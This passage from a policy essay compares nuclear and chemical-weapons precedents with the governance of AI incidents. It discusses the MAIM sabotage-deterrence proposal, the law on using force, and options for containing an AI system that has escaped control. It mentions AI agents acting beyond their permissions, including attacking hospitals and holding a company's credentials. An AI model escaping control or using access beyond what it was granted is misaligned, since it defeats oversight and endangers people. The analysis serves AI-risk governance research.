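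| What Taiwan does | Takes part in a meeting of governments | Opens its plants to inspectors |

The date of the agreement mattered because it determined which side had to win a vote. Taiwan's opponents at the IAEA needed a majority to stop the inspections, whereas at WHO Taiwan needed fresh approval every year. But signing early gave no lasting protection, because the IAEA could also have given notice to end the agreement. In a 1970s cable published by the National Security Archive, American diplomats doubted how long the agreements could survive because they were unsure of a majority on the board.

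American support helped prevent such a vote. Aninoiu reported in April 1972 that the United States and Canada were insisting on inspections, and that the Japanese head of the agency's legal department thought abandoning them would endanger Japan. When the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept existing US agreements with Taiwan in force. The fallback clause also made a ban less attractive to Beijing, because a ban would have replaced international inspectors with American ones at the plants the United States had supplied.

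Beijing at first opposed the inspections. Aninoiu reports that in November 1972 its officials told Canada they rejected any further contact between the agency and Taiwan. But Beijing had no vote in the agency. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, China applied to join only in September 1983, almost 12 years after the agency had expelled Taiwan's representatives, and became a member on 1 January 1984. By then the inspections were routine and served China's interests, because a Taiwanese bomb would most likely have been aimed at China.

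That interest probably explains more than the narrowness of the task does. Nuclear inspections restrict what Taiwan can do and give it little standing, while an observer's seat puts its minister in a hall full of governments. Narrowness does help, though. WHO's contact point in Taipei, a technical arrangement that few people notice, outlived the observer seat. An unrecognised authority may therefore find it easier to get its AI systems inspected than to join the body that sends the inspectors.

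### Taiwan's place in incident networks

Taiwan's computer emergency response teams have much better access than its health officials. They belong to FIRST, the international association that suspended its Russian members in 2022, and to APCERT, its Asia-Pacific equivalent, which also includes China's national team. Existing teams sponsor new applicants to FIRST, so governments don't have to vote on whether an applicant comes from a state. APCERT lists the Taiwanese teams under "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan used at the World Health Assembly.

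Taiwan has no comparable arrangement for AI. Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, without Taiwan or China, and there is no public sign that Taiwan has joined since. The network mainly coordinates testing and research, so membership would not give Taiwan an emergency line. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 connects only those two governments.

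Beijing suspended official communication with Taipei in 2016, which would matter if an AI agent running in a Taiwanese data centre began attacking hospitals in Shanghai. Beijing could ask Washington to pass on a warning, but that would invite American involvement in what it calls an internal affair. It would probably be quickest for the two sides' emergency response teams to talk directly, since their engineers could exchange network addresses without their governments speaking. The Taiwanese team could then ask the data centre's owner to stop the agent.

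Governments could prepare for such a case by adapting the three-way agreement. A state that exports advanced AI chips could require the buyer to accept inspections by a technical body, and keep the right to carry out inspections itself if that body were forced out for political reasons. Models trained on the listed chips could automatically become subject to inspection, as plutonium does when it forms in a listed reactor. However, inspectors could check every listed chip and still miss a copy of a model running elsewhere.

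## Sabotage, force and consent given under threat

American pressure ended Taiwan's nuclear weapons work without an attack, because Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence. A rival without that dependence is harder to persuade, and a government may turn to threats. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on threats of sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

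### The premises of MAIM

The proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates its premises for critics. A state that alone possessed such a system could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even be able to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. If the state lost control of the system, its allies would be in danger too. Other governments therefore have a motive to stop the project, whether or not the state could control the system. They also have the means, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are hard to put underground, and security at most laboratories is lax.

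The response would escalate in steps, giving the other side chances to back down. A government would begin with covert sabotage that degrades the training of a model, and could move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. It could escalate further to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

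*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says these threats are unlikely to be stable without some care. It recommends that governments discuss in advance which activities would provoke sabotage, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two more of the paper's conditions: data centres should be in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer people, and each side must be able to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Later, inspections would replace some of the spying. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry some of the warnings about what would provoke sabotage, though neither government has said it would use the channel that way.

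MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would survive to retaliate. But MAIM, as Hendrycks and Schmidt propose it, relies on pre-emption, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it more closely to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime might emerge without anyone planning it, but would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work.

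### Objections and replies

Arnold doubts that the two countries could see enough of each other's AI work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a capable model that had needed comparatively little computing power. A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Research is spread over many laboratories and sites, and spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets. Washington might make dangerous mistakes, either sabotaging a harmless project, such as a Chinese stockpile of chips for a national cloud service, or missing the project that mattered. MIRI finds a circular argument here as well, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry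 out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging inspections. The first point is fair, but the reply is persuasive only once the inspections exist, because a government with a policy of sabotage is more likely to act on a false alarm than one without.

The threshold for sabotage is also disputed. Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that automation increases gradually, so a government can keep taking small steps without any one of them justifying an attack, and that a threshold this close to superintelligence leaves little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that the threshold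 needn't be exact, since the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would provoke retaliation. This comparison is limited because a government would notice a blackout at home but may not know how much of a foreign laboratory's research is automated.

Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model. Computing equipment may be of several types, in many places and under different owners, so no single attack would reach most of it. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often kept sabotaging each other, and AI progress slowed but did not stop, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States might move its projects into hardened underground data centres or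 train models across many sites, but notes that computing is very centralised now and that the move would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja count this expense in MAIM's favour, because the move would take money from research and reveal the builder's intentions.

Both sides of this argument may be right at different times. MAIM would be most effective while data centres are easy to disrupt, but every credible threat gives their owners a reason to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

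Researchers also disagree about how a threatened state would behave. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government that stops a project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer it towards less dangerous methods. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable and devastating retaliation is highly likely. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong standard, because sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. This answers the point about deterrence, but the sabotaged country might still strike back at whoever it suspected.

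*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference from nuclear deterrence in a formula. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. The attacker gains nothing on average unless the value of success exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the threshold is about 122 when a first strike works nine times in ten, and 9,100 when it works one time in ten. Weapons that survive a first strike therefore make waiting attractive. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), the loser has no such weapons, because the winner dominates it completely. The loser also suffers the full disaster if the winner loses control of its AI, so neither side can count on being safe if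 it waits.

That result assumes complete domination. Delaney reports the contrary view that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, since governments can disconnect their command systems from outside networks. If some warheads survived, the loser could still retaliate and would have less reason to strike early.

Delaney also estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking China as the state that carries out the sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that someone can take MAIM seriously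 and still doubt that it would work.

Some critics prefer restraint and resilience to threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the rivals limit themselves and reassure each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can discourage attacks without slowing its own progress. A resilient industry would be harder to sabotage, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. The approach governments follow could depend on timing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and once fighting had begun, an attack on a data centre would seem much less extraordinary.

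### Deterring a project and containing a failure

MAIM is meant to influence a government that can still decide to stop. When an AI system has already escaped control, threatening its builder does nothing to the system. The government may now want the system stopped as much as its rivals do, but it would have reason to hide the escape, because loss of control is one of the things rivals would be prepared to attack over. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of discovering that its agents held the company's credentials. A laboratory that thought its report might lead to an air strike would probably have waited.

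The targets also differ. Training a superintelligent system would probably occupy very large data centres for months, whereas a trained agent needs far less equipment and could run on rented machines in several countries. Destroying the data centres where a developer trained the agent might prevent the next model but leave the agent running. Sabotage could contain an agent only if outsiders knew where it was and that no copy existed elsewhere, which the holder of the system is best placed to know.

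If the data centre's operator in the hospital case refused every request, the hospitals' government could consider breaking into the machines or bombing the building. Either would be containment at the source without consent, and the government would need a legal justification.

### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Some governments believe this right extends to attacks by armed groups based in a country that has not itself attacked anyone. They argue that the victim may use force in that country without its consent if its government is unwilling or unable to stop the group, because otherwise the victim would have to endure repeated attacks.

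In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Terranova traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which let a country at war act against enemy forces in neutral territory if the neutral government failed to stop them. Britain made a similar argument after its forces crossed into the United States in 1837 to destroy the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The doctrine became more prominent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again when the United States and its partners bombed the Islamic State group in Syria. The table gives the positions Terranova takes from a survey by the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks.

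| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Have invoked the doctrine explicitly | United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Turkey, Israel, Russia |
| Have used similar reasoning without the phrase | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | France, Denmark, Norway, India and others |
| Have rejected it | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba |

Russia's position has changed with its interests. It used the argument in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted that operations in Syria needed the Syrian government's consent or Security Council approval. Opponents mainly object that the state using force decides for itself whether the other government is unwilling or unable, and nobody has to verify that judgment. Support is so uneven that the doctrine is a claim by some states and hardly a settled rule.

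Terranova argues that if armed groups began to use AI as a weapon, the poorest countries would seldom be able to stop them, so the existing "unwilling or unable" doctrine would leave those countries the most exposed to foreign attack. The victim state might be no better at stopping the weapon, and the doctrine does not require it to be. She therefore proposes to drop the word "unable". A state could then use force only if the other government refused to deal with the threat and also refused help that could reasonably deal with it.

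This would suit AI incidents better than the present doctrine, because engineers with access to the system can often do more to contain an incident than military force can. Terranova deliberately leaves open how much help a government must accept, and governments would probably dispute that. The authority in the hospital case might welcome advice by telephone but refuse to let foreigners touch its machines. Her rule also assumes a single territorial government, whereas here the state that claims the territory may want to help but have no means of doing so, and the authority that has the means may refuse.

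### Accidents, necessity and countermeasures

Self-defence requires an armed attack, a term Terranova leaves undefined. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) reserves the term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Terranova accepts that a cyberattack could in theory qualify, but cites the view that few, if any, known cyberattacks have reached even the lower threshold of a use of force. An attack by an AI agent that caused many deaths by disabling hospitals might be an exception.

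It is less clear that something nobody launched can count as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought only the effects mattered, not the intention. However, they had in mind operations that somebody had launched and that did more damage than planned. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had specifically aimed at American ships. On either approach, an agent that broke into hospitals on its own initiative, during a test its operator believed was harmless, would be a doubtful basis for self-defence. The case for self-defence becomes stronger if the authority learns what the agent is doing and leaves it running in order to hurt the hospitals, because it would then be using the agent as a weapon. Even so, force would have to be necessary, and bombing a building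 is hard to justify if a copy of the agent may be somewhere else.

Countermeasures are easier to justify once a state has received a warning. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of others. A government that has received the hospitals' evidence can no longer say it did not know. If it does nothing, the hospitals' government could perhaps interfere reversibly with the data centre's connections. In a disputed territory, the pressure might fall on the claimant state, which could not make the authority comply.

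For the first hours of an unintended incident, necessity is probably a better justification than countermeasures, because it doesn't require wrongdoing by the other state. A short, narrow intrusion into a foreign server might qualify if patients were dying and disconnecting the hospitals had failed. Article 27 of the law commission's articles leaves open whether the intruding state must pay for the damage. Countermeasures become the better justification after the other state has been warned and has refused to act, but neither justification gives a government the right to bomb a data centre.

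### Stuxnet

The best-known act of sabotage against a state's technical programme was Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which have never formally acknowledged it. It reached the equipment controlling Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz and made some of them spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. According to MIRI, it affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges at Natanz.

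The worm spread beyond Natanz, and by September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Its makers had set it to stop spreading after a date in 2012. It caused little physical damage at other sites because its destructive part worked only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. Targeting it so narrowly required detailed knowledge of the plant, which an outside body would rarely have about a data centre whose owner keeps changing the equipment.

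Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months. Estimates of how long the sabotage delayed its nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. By late 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it then removed about two-thirds of them, far more than sabotage had destroyed.

A delay that made little difference to a decades-long programme could matter more in an AI incident. If sabotage stopped an agent for two days, the hospitals might have time to fix the flaws it was using. But the outsiders would be releasing their own software into a foreign network, and it might spread to countries that had not agreed to the operation. By contrast, police who removed botnets controlled the servers that sent the deletion command and had the backing of a court or prosecutor.

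### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June. It dropped its heaviest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and fired missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attacks destroyed Natanz's above-ground enrichment plant and several buildings at Isfahan, and severely damaged Fordow. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

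The damage to buildings was easier to assess than what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Containers of this material can fit in ordinary vehicles. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left. They returned to the Bushehr power station in August and later to other undamaged sites, but by November 2025 they had still not entered the bombed sites or verified the stock. A second American and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, made access and verification even harder.

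Iran had also contributed to this loss by restricting inspections since 2021, after the United States left the 2015 agreement. But inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium until shortly before the first attack. Afterwards they could not say with confidence where the uranium was.

This outcome complicates the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja draw between MAIM and the pre-emption of Iran's programme. MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, and the use of force in Iran left outsiders able to see much less. An air strike on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips and activity logs, leaving investigators unable to tell whether the model had already been copied elsewhere.

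### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013 because the United States was threatening to bomb it. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, estimated that more than 1,400 people had died and prepared air strikes, although Congress's approval was doubtful. Russia, Assad's ally, then proposed that Syria hand over its weapons, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the convention, endorsed the plan.

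The United States no longer regarded Assad as Syria's legitimate leader and had accepted an opposition coalition as the representative of the Syrian people. It still had to deal with Assad because his army held the weapons.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its army packed them and drove them through a civil war to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The last load left on 23 June 2014, more than four months late. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest by January 2016. The threat got Assad to negotiate, but Russia's guarantee probably mattered too, because it gave him reason to believe that disarming would prevent the attack. Under the arrangement, foreign governments depended on his cooperation until the removal was complete.

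Consent given under threat may not be legally valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one party obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Outsiders who rely on a state's consent to act also need that consent to be valid. Syria never tried to withdraw on this ground, and the Security Council's endorsement would have made that difficult. Engineers who entered a data centre after a similar threat would want Security Council endorsement before starting work.

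The larger failure was that Syria had not given up everything. Its forces repeatedly attacked with chlorine from 2014. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a year later chlorine killed 43 in Douma. The bargain had not removed chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, but the sarin meant that Syria had either kept some of its stock or made more. An OPCW team had been questioning Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 of the 26 issues it had raised were still open at the end of 2024. Meanwhile, the original threat had become much weaker. Russian aircraft had been in Syria since 2015, and Russia used its veto to prevent Security Council penalties. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018, but Assad still did not fully disclose his programme.

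The OPCW's neutrality came into dispute when it began to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its fact-finding mission had reported only whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify the attackers. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal in 2017. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself, a decision Russia and Syria denounced as political. Syria refused to deal with the new investigators.

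Critics also relied on two former OPCW inspectors who disputed the evidence that aircraft had dropped the chlorine cylinders found in Douma. Their doubts deserved an answer, but the OPCW at first focused too much on their breach of confidentiality. In 2023 its investigators examined the alternative explanations and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The OPCW has made findings against both the government and its enemies, so it is unlikely that its inspectors were simply serving one side. But naming the attackers did make a hostile government less willing to admit inspectors. The IAEA avoids this problem at Zaporizhzhia by not saying who fired.

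Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. An OPCW team began visiting sites in March 2025, including some that Assad's government had never declared. Looting and air strikes had damaged some of the more than 100 suspected sites on the OPCW's list. Israel had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall to stop others from acquiring the weapons. The OPCW warned that such strikes could contaminate the area and destroy evidence.

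Inspectors therefore got better access from a government that wanted to be rid of the weapons than from one that had given them up to avoid being bombed. The 2013 threat was still worth making, in that it led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes that Assad could otherwise have used. A similar bargain over a dangerous AI model would probably achieve less, because an army could hide a copy without the tanks, laboratories and trucks that helped reveal Syria's omissions.

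### Measures against a system outside all control

If copies of an AI system were running in many countries and nobody could find them all, neither sabotaging one data centre nor getting one government's consent would stop it. Gruetzemacher points to a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer of RAND that examined worldwide options for such a case: using other AI tools against the system, shutting down the internet, and disabling electronics across wide areas with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

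The AI tools, the internet shutdown and the nuclear explosions would all affect people who had nothing to do with the failure. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital networks could cause supply chains to collapse, and that losing electricity could affect the life support of billions. AI tools might do less damage, but somebody would have to release them into other people's computers without being sure how they would behave. An internet shutdown would need the cooperation of network operators in nearly every country. One nuclear-armed state could set off the explosions alone, but other governments might mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear war.

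No treaty establishes who could order any of this. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to authorise drastic measures more readily if they believe their societies would survive them, so he recommends preparing food supplies, medicine production and backup power. These preparations need no foreign government's consent and would be useful in other disasters. However, they would mainly protect the countries that could afford them, and those countries' governments might then find it easier to order a shutdown whose worst effects fell elsewhere.
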